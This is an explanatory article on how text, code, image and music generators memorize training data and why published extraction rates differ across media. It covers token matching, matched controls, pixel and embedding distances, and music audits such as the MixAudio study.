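# Why verbatim memorization differs across text, audio, image and code models

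## How text, code, image and audio models learn and generate

Generative models are neural networks that learn from large collections of text, program code, images or sound and then produce new examples. Occasionally an output repeats a training item exactly, or so closely that a person would call it a copy. Researchers observe this much more often in some media than in others. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues picked 1,800 passages of GPT-2 output that they suspected were memorized, and found that more than 600 were word-for-word training text (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2020). Nasr, Hayes and colleagues had to generate 175 million images to find about a hundred copies (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023). In music, Kim, Kim and colleagues searched 994 generated instrument tracks and found one copy of a recording that they had not supplied as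 input (*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, 2026). *YuE* (2025), which describes an open song generator of the same name, reports no substantial copying.

These counts can't be read as a ranking because the testers gave their models different cues and judged the outputs by different standards. The gap may come as much from the tests as from the media. How each model works may also contribute, since a model that writes one word at a time can be tested in different ways from one that turns random noise into a picture.

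### Next-token prediction in text and code

A language model treats a document as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way to choose the tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words get their own token, while a rare surname or a serial number is split into several. Joining the tokens reproduces the original string exactly.

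Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "once upon a", for instance, "time" should get nearly all of it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise this product for the training documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model that did this perfectly would memorize which token follows every prefix in its training set. On average, large models fall far short of that. GPT-2's error was only about 10 percent lower on its training text than on text it had not trained on. An average over millions of passages can hide the few hundred memorized ones that extraction studies look for, but many researchers took such small gaps to mean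 that language models hardly memorize.

To generate text, the model takes an opening, picks a next token, appends it and repeats. It is called autoregressive because it conditions each step on everything before it. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so a given opening always leads to the same continuation. Under top-k sampling it draws at random from the k most probable tokens, so the outputs vary. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability that a model generates a given continuation from a given prompt as the product of the continuation's token probabilities, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. Anyone with access to these probabilities can therefore calculate, without generating a passage, how likely the model is to produce it.

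Code models work the same way as text models but are trained on code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes next-token prediction as their most basic training task. Many code models also learn to generate the missing lines in a function from the lines before and after the gap, as autocomplete must when a programmer is typing in the middle of a file. The prompt that leads a model to reproduce a piece of training code can therefore include the code that came after it as well as the code that came before. The learning procedure is otherwise the same, so any other difference in memorization between code and prose has to come from the training data or from how memorization is tested.

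### Codecs for sound and images

A digital recording holds tens of thousands of numerical samples per second. Early audio models predicted these samples one at a time, which is very slow. Most music generators now work on a much shorter sequence produced by a codec, a pair of learned networks in which an encoder compresses the sound and a decoder reconstructs it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates the length of this sequence for MusicGen, an open music generator from 2023. MusicGen's codec splits the sound into 50 frames per second and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token is an index into a codebook, a table of 2,048 stored vectors. A second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes 6,000.

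The four tokens of a frame refine one another, in a scheme called residual vector quantization. The encoder turns the frame into a vector e. The codec finds the nearest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from e, looks for the entry in the second codebook that is nearest to the remainder, and carries on through the fourth:

r₀ = e, and for q = 1, …, 4: z_q = the index of the entry in codebook q nearest to r_(q−1); r_q = r_(q−1) − that entry

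The indices z₁ to z₄ are the tokens. The codec discards r₄, the part that no codebook accounted for. An index into 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, so MusicGen's tokens come to 2,200 bits per second, whereas the same sound at 32,000 samples per second and the usual 16 bits per sample takes 512,000. Unlike a text model, which can reproduce memorized text exactly, a model that had memorized every token of a recording could return only the decoder's approximation of the original waveform.

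The language model then predicts these tokens much as it would predict words. MusicGen saves time by producing one token from each codebook at every step, with each finer codebook one frame behind the next coarser one. A 30-second clip therefore takes 1,503 steps instead of 6,000. In other systems, a language model first generates "semantic" tokens, which in most designs keep pitch, lyrics and timing, and a second model fills in the timbre and room acoustics. Such a system could repeat a melody token for token and still give it a new sound.

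Images go through the same kind of conversion. The first autoregressive image models predicted pixels row by row, which takes a lot of computation at any useful resolution. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2025) describes the replacement, a codec called VQ-GAN. Its encoder reduces the image to a small grid of vectors, and a learned codebook turns each vector into a token. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, learns to predict the tokens, and the decoder turns a generated sequence back into pixels. The probability of an image is then the same product of token probabilities as for a sentence. The model can also complete an image when given the first part of its token sequence.

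One network can handle several media once they are all converted into tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that processes text, images and audio under a single autoregressive objective. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, identifies the tokenizer as the bottleneck of such designs, because quantization discards information before the data reaches the transformer.

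### Diffusion, captions and guidance

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training a program takes a clean image x, picks a time step t at random, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The factor aₜ falls from 1 at the first time step, where the image is untouched, to 0 at the last, where only noise remains. The network receives x′ and t and predicts the noise ε, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure random noise, estimates the noise with the network, removes a little of it, and repeats this over many steps until a picture remains. Every step revises the whole picture, so there is no equivalent of a prefix. A new draw of starting noise normally gives a new image.

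Many systems run this procedure on a compressed version of the image or recording, a grid or sequence of real-valued vectors, and then use a decoder to convert the result back into an image or recording. Flow matching, a closely related method, is common in recent music generators. It trains the network to predict the direction from noise to data. For a point on the straight line between a noise sample ε and a clean example h, the target is h − ε. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted directions to a finished output.

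Diffusion models have no simple counterpart to the probability product. Nasr and colleagues note that even the training loss of a single image varies with how much noise the program adds and which noise it draws. A tester usually has to estimate how likely an image is to appear by generating many outputs and counting matches, which is partly why extraction studies on image models need such large samples.

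To let users control what appears, developers train on images paired with captions. A text encoder turns each caption into numbers that the network receives along with the noisy image. At generation time, the user's prompt takes the caption's place. Someone trying to recover a particular training image can use its caption as the prompt, much as they would use a prefix with a text model. The caption is a looser cue because it describes the image without containing any part of it. Captions for music are scarce, and some developers use language models to write them. Music generators also accept more specific cues, such as lyrics, a melody or a reference recording. If the model continues the recording, the recording works much like a text prefix.

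Prompts alone often steer a diffusion model only weakly, and most systems strengthen them with classifier-free guidance. During training the program drops the caption at random from some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each generation step the system runs the network both ways and amplifies the difference:

guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

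Here w is the guidance weight. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one value in the image without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight of 1 gives 0.5, the same as the prediction with the prompt, while a weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. Higher weights make outputs follow the prompt more closely and resemble one another more.

### Medium and generation method are separate

In 2023, the best-known text systems roughly all used next-token prediction and the best-known image systems used diffusion, but a model's medium is no longer a reliable guide to its method. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an addendum to GPT-4o's safety documentation that the model's image generation is autoregressive, whereas its earlier image generator, DALL·E, is a diffusion model.

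Some language models now generate text by diffusion, using masking instead of noise. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) studies two of them, LLaDA and Dream, which have seven to eight billion weights. During training, a random share of the tokens in a passage is masked, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts from masked positions and fills in several at a time, in an order set by its decoding rule, often starting with the most confident predictions. A tester can therefore supply the end of a passage, or both the beginning and the end, and have the model fill in the rest.

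| Medium | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-2, Llama 3.1 | LLaDA, Dream |
| Code | most code models | Diffusion Coder |
| Images | VAR, RAR, GPT-4o image generation | Stable Diffusion, Imagen, DALL-E 2 |
| Music | MusicGen, MusicLM | Stable Audio 2 |

Some systems fit neither column. MAR, one of the image models that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested, has an autoregressive backbone but generates each token with a small diffusion model, and several music systems use a language model to plan a song and diffusion to produce the audio. GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion differ in both medium and generation method, so if one copies more of its training data, either difference could be the cause. Only comparisons along a row or down a column of the table can separate the two.

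### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) give a small example of a model retaining a training item. They trained a language model that predicts one character at a time on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added a single sentence: "My social security number is 078-05-1120". The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the articles by rote. When the researchers entered the sentence up to "078-" and took the most probable character at each step, the model completed the number.

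Memorization here means that the weights hold information about this particular number that no general pattern in English or in financial news could supply. Extraction happens when someone enters the opening of the sentence and the model outputs the digits. In membership inference, the tester already has the full sentence, including the digits, and wants to know only whether the training data contained it. The tester commonly computes a score, such as the probability that the model gives the sentence, and answers yes if the score passes a threshold.

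The same researchers also measured memorization without extracting anything. They inserted "The random number is 281265017" into the training text, then calculated the trained model's probability for that sentence and for others with different digits. The inserted sentence was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the next, which differed by one digit. Comparing similar sentences is essential because a sentence can be probable either because the model memorized it or because it is predictable English. A good model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

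A model can memorize passages that no one will ever extract. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives to 50-token passages from books in its training data with those for comparable text outside it. For some books, a probability above 10⁻²⁷ was too high to be explained by the text being predictable, yet nobody could draw enough samples to expect a passage near that threshold to appear. Failing to extract an item therefore doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. In image models, too, extraction can find fewer training items than a membership test identifies. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images with small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, and recovered 2.5 percent of the dataset. Their membership test identified 71 percent of the training pictures it examined, at a false-alarm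 rate of 1 percent.

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data in language models, explains that measures of memorization and attacks on privacy all compare the model's probability for some tokens with a reference, and that extraction also depends on the prompt, the decoding method and the number of samples. An extraction rate therefore reflects both the model and the test, and either can make it low.

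Research on extraction largely began with *The Secret Sharer*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, which recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on Enron emails. The early targets were small models, and the attacker often knew what kind of secret to look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then studied GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, without looking for a particular kind of secret. They generated many passages and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as how much more probability GPT-2 gave a passage than another language model did. OpenAI helped confirm the matches, which included source code, chat logs and one person's full contact details. The 2023 image study used the same approach of generating first and filtering afterwards, with training captions as prompts.

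## What counts as a copy in each medium

To count how often a model reproduces its training data, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when an output matches a training item. For text, the rule can be that the two strings are identical. A model almost never reproduces an image or a recording with every pixel or sample unchanged, so the researcher has to choose a measure of similarity and a cutoff. Every such rule misses some real copies and counts some outputs that aren't copies.

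### Matching tokens in text and code

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for language models. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, enters the prefix, and lets the model continue by greedy decoding. The test succeeds only if the continuation matches the suffix token for token. The same test works for code.

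Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes. When the researchers gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, its greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the exact test recorded a failure. To catch such cases, a tester can allow a small distance between two token sequences b and c. Two distances are in common use:

Hamming(b, c) = the number of positions at which b and c have different tokens

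Levenshtein(b, c) = the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn b into c

Suppose the target is "it was the best of times", the output is "was the best of times it", and each word is one token. Every position differs, so the Hamming distance is 6. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the first word of the target and adding it at the end produces the output. Levenshtein distance is therefore the better choice when a model drops or adds a word early in a passage. A typical tolerance is 5 tokens in a 50-token suffix.

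Both distances compare only wording, so a function with every variable renamed can be far from the original by either measure and still do exactly the same thing.

### Separating memory from predictability

A language model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the wording is predictable enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measure how often this happens by running the same test on text the model can't have memorized. They call this a matched comparison.

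A deliberately silly test shows why memorization tests need a comparison with text the model wasn't trained on. It asks OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat a 50-token passage word for word. The model succeeded on 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff, so its success on the training passages isn't evidence of extraction. A more serious test has the same weakness. It searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. A slightly relaxed version got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training.

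A matched comparison begins with the passages to test, called candidates, and a set of controls. The controls should resemble the candidates in source, format and length, but come from outside the training data. The tester fixes the prompts, the decoding rule and the score before looking at any results, and then scores every passage in the same way. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the suffix after its prefix. With N controls, a candidate s gets what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

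p(s) = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

In an example with nine controls, three score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, and the other six score below 0.05. No control scores as high as a candidate at 0.45, so that candidate's p-value is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Two controls score higher than a candidate at 0.10, so its p-value is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 10 percent would call only the candidate at 0.45 memorized.

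The formula works because, if a candidate were just another unseen passage of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in ten. This is true for any model and any shape of score distribution. With nine controls, the p-value can never fall below 0.1, so a stricter test needs more controls.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, the version without instruction training. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. At most four controls can score higher than a candidate above this threshold, so the candidate's p-value is at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1 percent.

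The first test used greedy decoding, which scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages. The certified false-positive level was 1.84 percent, which corresponds to 91 completed controls, since (1 + 91)/5,001 = 1.84 percent. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) may therefore reflect predictability, but the comparison can't identify which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74 percent of the training passages, and the false-positive level fell to 0.04 percent. That level reflects a single completed control, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

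When suffixes are scored by their probability under top-k sampling, the threshold for counting one as memorized depends heavily on its length. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95, because some unseen passages are almost that predictable. A 50-token suffix needs only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers estimate that 2.64 percent of the 50-token suffixes are detectably memorized, against 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. The raw greedy rate, by contrast, was ten times as high for the 10-token suffixes as for the 50-token ones.

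The reliability of a p-value depends on the controls. If they are less predictable than the candidates, the cutoff is too low and the test produces too many claims. Training text in some of the controls makes the cutoff too high, so the test produces too few. No good control can exist for some works, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write new ones to compare them with.

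To test one book instead of a population of passages, the researchers use a later book by the same author as a control and set the cutoff at the control's highest score. They first remove borrowed text from the control. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama 3.1's training data. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, while only one passage of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* scores above the cutoff.

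### Completing text after its removal from training

Some researchers doubt that completing a passage shows that the passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with GPT-2's design on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of each document and checked whether they produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these openings exactly. The researchers removed every exact copy of the completed sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of those sequences.

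The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which also removed any stretch of training text that shared a run of n consecutive tokens with a target. With n = 5, the retrained model completed about 1 percent. The researchers then looked for text similar to a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived deletion and found near-duplicates of every one, which explained the large drop. The completions that remained under the strictest filter tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model inventing a distinctive passage by itself.

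Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They took recent texts that the models could hardly have seen, such as a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones. In another, they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes how the tokenizer splits the words. After a little further training on the token-replaced copies, even a model with half a billion weights completed the original word for word, although a search of its training data for long runs of the original's tokens would have found nothing.

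*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the deletion experiment with OLMo 2. The researchers sampled 1,000 sequences that a partly trained model with about 1.5 billion weights had memorized, again with 25-token prefixes and suffixes, and replaced every training sequence that contained one of them. The retrained model completed 74.4 percent of the deleted sequences. Many of the memorized documents were software licenses and other boilerplate, which websites reproduce in many slightly different versions. That may be why the figure is so much higher than 40 percent.

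In reply, Cooper and colleagues say that near-duplicates should count as training data. If a model saw a license with a different copyright year, completing the usual wording is still memorization. They call a passage unseen only if nothing in the training data is within a stated distance of it. They also point out that the deletion experiments didn't remove near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen.

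The results mostly support this reply. The 40 and 74 percent figures come from deleting exact copies only. The five-token filter removed far more of the near-duplicates, and most of what remained was predictable text, which would have high control scores in a matched comparison. But the experiments also show that a completed passage can't prove that a particular document was in the training data, since the model may have learned the words from another version. The model may also still produce a document's text after a developer deletes that exact text on request.

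### Measuring distances between images

For images, Nasr and colleagues replaced exact matching with a distance between pixel values. If a and b are two images with d values each, scaled from 0 to 1, the distance is

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted a Stable Diffusion output as a copy if the root-mean-square difference between its pixel values and those of a training image, on a scale of 0 to 1, was at most 0.15. An output would just qualify if every value was off by 0.15, or if three quarters of the image was identical and the rest was off by 0.3. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this measure. The rule identified 94 copies, and a manual check of the 1,000 most suspicious outputs found 13 more near-copies.

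The rule excludes some resemblances that people may care about. Asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognizable portrait, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so the portrait didn't count as a copy. Cropping also complicates the comparison, because Stable Diffusion trains on random square crops of photographs that aren't square. A proper comparison therefore has to try every possible alignment.

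Pixel distance can also make unrelated images look like copies. To find likely copies, the researchers generated 500 images from each caption and looked for groups of at least ten that were nearly identical. Many images appeared similar only because they shared a gray background. The researchers solved this by cutting each image into 16 tiles and using the largest distance between corresponding tiles, so two images had to be close in every tile to match.

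The problem was worse with the small models trained on CIFAR-10. Even with a cutoff of 0.05, a third of the one they had used for Stable Diffusion, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies and green landscapes. A generated sky is close to a training sky because all skies are alike at that size. The researchers therefore asked whether an output x̂ was unusually close to one training image x compared with the 50 training images nearest to it:

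relative distance = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (0.5 × the average ℓ₂ distance from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

In one example, an output with a sky was 0.06 from the nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. In another, the nearest image was 0.07 away and almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. By raw distance, the sky is the closer match, although the second output is the real copy. Relative distance corrects this by dividing the distance to the nearest image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest neighbors. If that average were 0.065 for the sky and 0.2 for the second output, the relative distances would be about 1.8 and 0.7, and the copy would have the lower score.

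Another approach is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to describe an image. SSCD, a network built for copy detection, gives an image and its edited versions similar embeddings, even after cropping, recoloring or other changes that would ruin a pixel comparison. Testers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Embeddings are also much shorter than lists of pixel values, which makes large searches practical. Nasr and colleagues looked for duplicates among 160 million training images using 512 numbers per image from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Comparing 786,432 pixel values for every pair would have been impossible. However, an embedding that captures what a picture shows can be similar for two different photographs of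 the same thing. On CIFAR-10, neither CLIP embeddings nor a standard measure of perceived similarity reliably identified the copies.

### Comparing recordings

In music, an output can copy the sound of a recording, its melody and harmony, or both. Phone apps that recognize a song from a few seconds of audio use fingerprints, which record fine details of the sound. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) explains that fingerprints don't help detect copying in generated music because generators don't usually reproduce those details. Researchers have tried four other kinds of test.

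Token tests compare the codec tokens of two recordings. In MusicGen's test, two recordings matched if at least 80 percent of their tokens were the same at the same positions. Kim and colleagues describe a version that uses only the coarsest of the codec's token levels. A test in the style of MusicLM, Google's 2023 music generator, instead counts how often each token occurs in each recording and measures how much change it would take to turn one set of counts into the other. The tokens can therefore come in a different order, but changes in the sound can still change the tokens.

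Spectrogram tests compare pictures of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Barnett and colleagues mention an earlier study of generated sound effects that defined a copy as a nearly identical spectrogram but didn't check its results with listeners. Because a spectrogram represents the sound itself, a melody in a new key or on another instrument would produce a different one.

General audio embeddings work like those for images. CLAP comes from a network trained to match sounds with text descriptions, and MERT from one trained on music recordings. To find music that might have influenced the output of VampNet, an open music generator, Barnett and colleagues cut songs into three-second clips and used CLAP and another embedding to search five million clips from the model's training data. They took the idea of comparing small pieces from a study of image copying that divided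 image embeddings into chunks, and they checked their similarity scores with human listeners. However, a clip can sound similar to the original without sharing its melody.

Version identification, which comes from research on cover songs, uses networks trained to recognize the same composition in different performances, even if the key, tempo and instruments change. These networks can find a copied tune in a new arrangement, which the other tests are likely to miss. They can also flag music that shares only common material, such as a stock chord progression.

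### The MixAudio audit

Kim and colleagues compared most of these approaches in an October 2026 audit of MixAudio, a music generator built by their company, Neutune. MixAudio generates stems, the separate instrument tracks that make up a song. For each stem, it takes a short recording as a prompt to set the timbre and playing style. It can also take a mix of the song's other stems, called the context, to set the harmony and rhythm.

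The researchers examined 994 generated stems from melodic instruments. They made half with inputs from tracks that the model hadn't been trained on. For the other half, they gave the model the same inputs it had received with a track during training, the setting most likely to bring out memorized music. They then searched the training data for the closest match to each stem, using four systems: CLAP, MERT, and two version identification models, CLEWS and the company's own musicDNA. They set each system's cutoff to flag the 25 closest matches among the 497 stems from unseen tracks, and applied the same cutoff to the other half.

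Together the four systems flagged 171 stems. Three listeners compared each stem with the training stem it resembled, both in isolation and within the music, without knowing which system had flagged it. They gave the same verdict on 84 percent of the comparisons and settled the rest by majority vote or by listening together. They confirmed 32 as reproductions and rejected the other 139, most of which shared no melody or chord progression with the training stem.

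| Test | Confirmed reproductions found, out of 32 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA (version identification) | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS (version identification) | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP (general embedding) | 1 | 55 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 1 | at least 33 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 0 | 4 |

MERT also missed most of the reproductions. CLAP and MERT mainly responded to timbre, so they often matched stems with the same kind of sound but different notes. The token tests failed even though the confirmed cases were close matches in sound. However, the researchers ran both token tests on MixAudio's own tokens, and the tests might do better with the codecs they were designed for.

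Of the 32 reproductions, 31 were what the researchers call duplicates. In these cases, the training data contained a second registration of the recording used in the prompt, often because a producer had delivered it twice under different contracts. The output matched this second copy, but the model could have copied the music from the prompt instead of from memory, and a listener can't tell which. Only one output clearly reproduced a training recording that the user hadn't supplied. The reproduction rate is 0.1 percent if an audit counts only that case and 3.2 percent if it also counts the duplicates.

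The researchers regenerated this stem eight times from its original inputs, using a different random seed each time, and every output passed musicDNA's similarity cutoff. When they removed the surrounding music, the stem did not reappear in any of eight attempts. The surrounding music clearly triggered the reproduction here, but a single case can't establish a general rule.

Several features of the audit limit what it can show about the tests. The listeners co-wrote the paper, and musicDNA is their own product. musicDNA and CLEWS also helped choose which stems the listeners heard, but the token tests didn't, so the listeners wouldn't have heard a copy that only a token test could catch. None of the 32 cases was a melody copied in a different timbre, which is the kind of copy version identification is meant to detect. MixAudio doesn't generate vocals or take lyrics as a cue, and the researchers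 expect a system that does to copy more compositions. The audit also left out bass and drum stems.

### What the published music audits could detect

Six earlier papers on music generators report checks for memorization. Kim and colleagues compare their methods:

| System | Training music compared with the output | Test | Rule for a match | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | only the song it was continuing | listening | listeners' judgment | yes |
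| MusicLM | only the song it was continuing | tokens | cutoff set on known non-matches | no |
| MusicGen | only the song it was continuing | tokens | 80 percent of tokens equal | no |
| Stable Audio 2 | the training set | CLAP | cutoff set by hand | yes |
| Stable Audio Open | the training set | CLAP | cutoff set by hand | yes |
| YuE | the training set | version identification | none; compares distributions | no |

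The checks of Jukebox, MusicLM and MusicGen could only find copies of the song that the model was continuing. The Stable Audio checks searched more widely, but they relied on CLAP, which found only one of the 32 reproductions in the MixAudio audit. Findings of little or no copying in these papers therefore rule out only the kinds that their methods could detect.

*YuE* describes a check that was more likely to find copied melodies. The developers took 1,200 songs from the training data, gave the model 30 seconds of each along with its lyrics, and had it generate a new song. They then compared every generated song with every original, using the version identification model ByteCover2, and examined the highest 1 percent of the similarity scores. These were clearly lower than the scores for known cover versions, and not especially high compared with those for ordinary songs of the same genre.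 The developers noticed some short repeated patterns, mainly in percussion, and concluded that the model doesn't copy extensively.

That conclusion is reasonable for copying on a large scale, but the method could easily miss a smaller number of copies. Comparing 1,200 songs with 1,200 others gives 1.44 million pairs, so the top 1 percent contains 14,400. If YuE had reproduced 100 songs in full, those pairs would make up less than 1 percent of the scores the developers examined, and the median would hardly change. They also chose a model that compares whole songs instead of a newer one that compares short segments, so a copied chorus in an otherwise new song might not have scored very high. The developers would have learned more by counting the generated songs that came closer to their own source than unrelated songs ever do.

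### Putting the tests on a common scale

Even with the same model and data, the choice of test can change an extraction rate by a factor of ten or more, as the Wikipedia and MixAudio results show. Rates from different media are also based on different amounts of content. A 50-token suffix is a sentence or two of English but, at MusicGen's 200 tokens per second, only a quarter of a second of music, while an image test usually covers the whole picture. The cues differ too, since a caption reveals less than a prefix does.

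The matched comparison could remove one of these differences, because it works with any score and any medium. Testers could set their cutoffs so that unseen items pass equally often, say one time in a thousand, whether the items are paragraphs, photographs or songs. Nasr and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models on a random half of the collection, so the other half could serve as controls. The MixAudio audit already comes close to such a comparison. At the same cutoff, musicDNA flagged 34 of the 497 stems made from training tracks and 25 of the 497 made from supposedly unseen tracks. But nine of those 25 matched a second registration of the prompt's recording in the training data, so the model had been trained on those recordings. The Wikipedia passage that overlapped with OLMo's training text had the same flaw.

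Tests with equal false-positive rates could still differ in how well they find real copies. To measure this, researchers would need to plant known items in each model's training data and count how many each test recovers, using cues that reveal a similar amount about the target. Until the tests match on both measures, a higher extraction rate for text than for images or music doesn't show that text models memorize more.

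## How tokens and sequence length affect exact reproduction

Most tests for exact copies compare tokens, which can make music and image models look less prone to copying than text models. Text tokens determine the text exactly, but two recordings that sound identical may have different tokens. Music and images also take more than the 50 tokens used in most text tests, so a model has more chances to get a token wrong.

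### Similar sounds with different tokens

A codec picks the nearest codebook entry for each frame of sound. If a frame lies about halfway between two entries, a tiny change in the sound can switch which one the codec picks. The later codebooks encode whatever the first one left over, so their tokens change too.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a frame is a single number, that the first codebook contains 0 and 1, and that the second contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A frame of 0.49 is nearest to 0 in the first codebook, which leaves a remainder of 0.49, and that is nearest to 0.5 in the second. A frame of 0.51 is nearest to 1, which leaves −0.49, and that is nearest to −0.5. The two frames share no tokens, but the decoder uses the sum of the entries, which is 0.5 in both cases.

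A token test could therefore miss a generated recording that sounds the same as a training recording. In the MixAudio audit, the token tests missed nearly all the reproductions that listeners confirmed. One image model reproduced training pictures without reproducing their tokens.

Timing causes a similar problem. If MusicGen reproduced a melody one frame late, no listener would notice the 20-millisecond delay, but a test that compares tokens position by position could find very few matches.

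The way developers prepare recordings may also make them harder to memorize token for token. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) introduced MusicGen, which they trained on 30-second excerpts that start at random points in a track. Unless two excerpts start a whole number of frames apart, their frames cover slightly different stretches of sound, so some of the tokens for the same passage will probably differ. By contrast, copies of a paragraph nearly always give a text model the same tokens. The paper doesn't test how much this difference affects memorization.

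Two clips can also match on their coarse tokens and still sound different. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that first generates 25 semantic tokens per second of audio, then 600 acoustic tokens per second that fill in the sound. When the researchers held the semantic tokens fixed and ran the second stage several times, the results shared a genre, a rhythm and part of the main melody, but differed in reverb and distortion, and sometimes in the instruments. An exact match on MusicLM's semantic tokens therefore means that the model has repeated the outline of a piece of music, but not necessarily its whole melody or the sound of the recording.

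### The length calculation

If a model gives each token of a target the same probability q, the chance of sampling all n tokens correctly is qⁿ. The table shows how quickly this falls as n grows when q is 0.99. The last column gives the q needed for an exact match once in 1,000 attempts.

| Target | Tokens | Chance of an exact match if q = 0.99 | q needed for a chance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
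| Usual suffix in a text test | 50 | 0.61 | 0.871 |
| Five seconds of MusicLM's semantic tokens | 125 | 0.28 | 0.946 |
| Five seconds of MusicGen's first codebook | 250 | 0.08 | 0.973 |
| One VAR image | 680 | 0.001 | 0.990 |

VAR builds a 256-by-256-pixel image from 680 tokens, arranged in ten square grids that run from coarse to fine and are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16 tokens wide. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing it.

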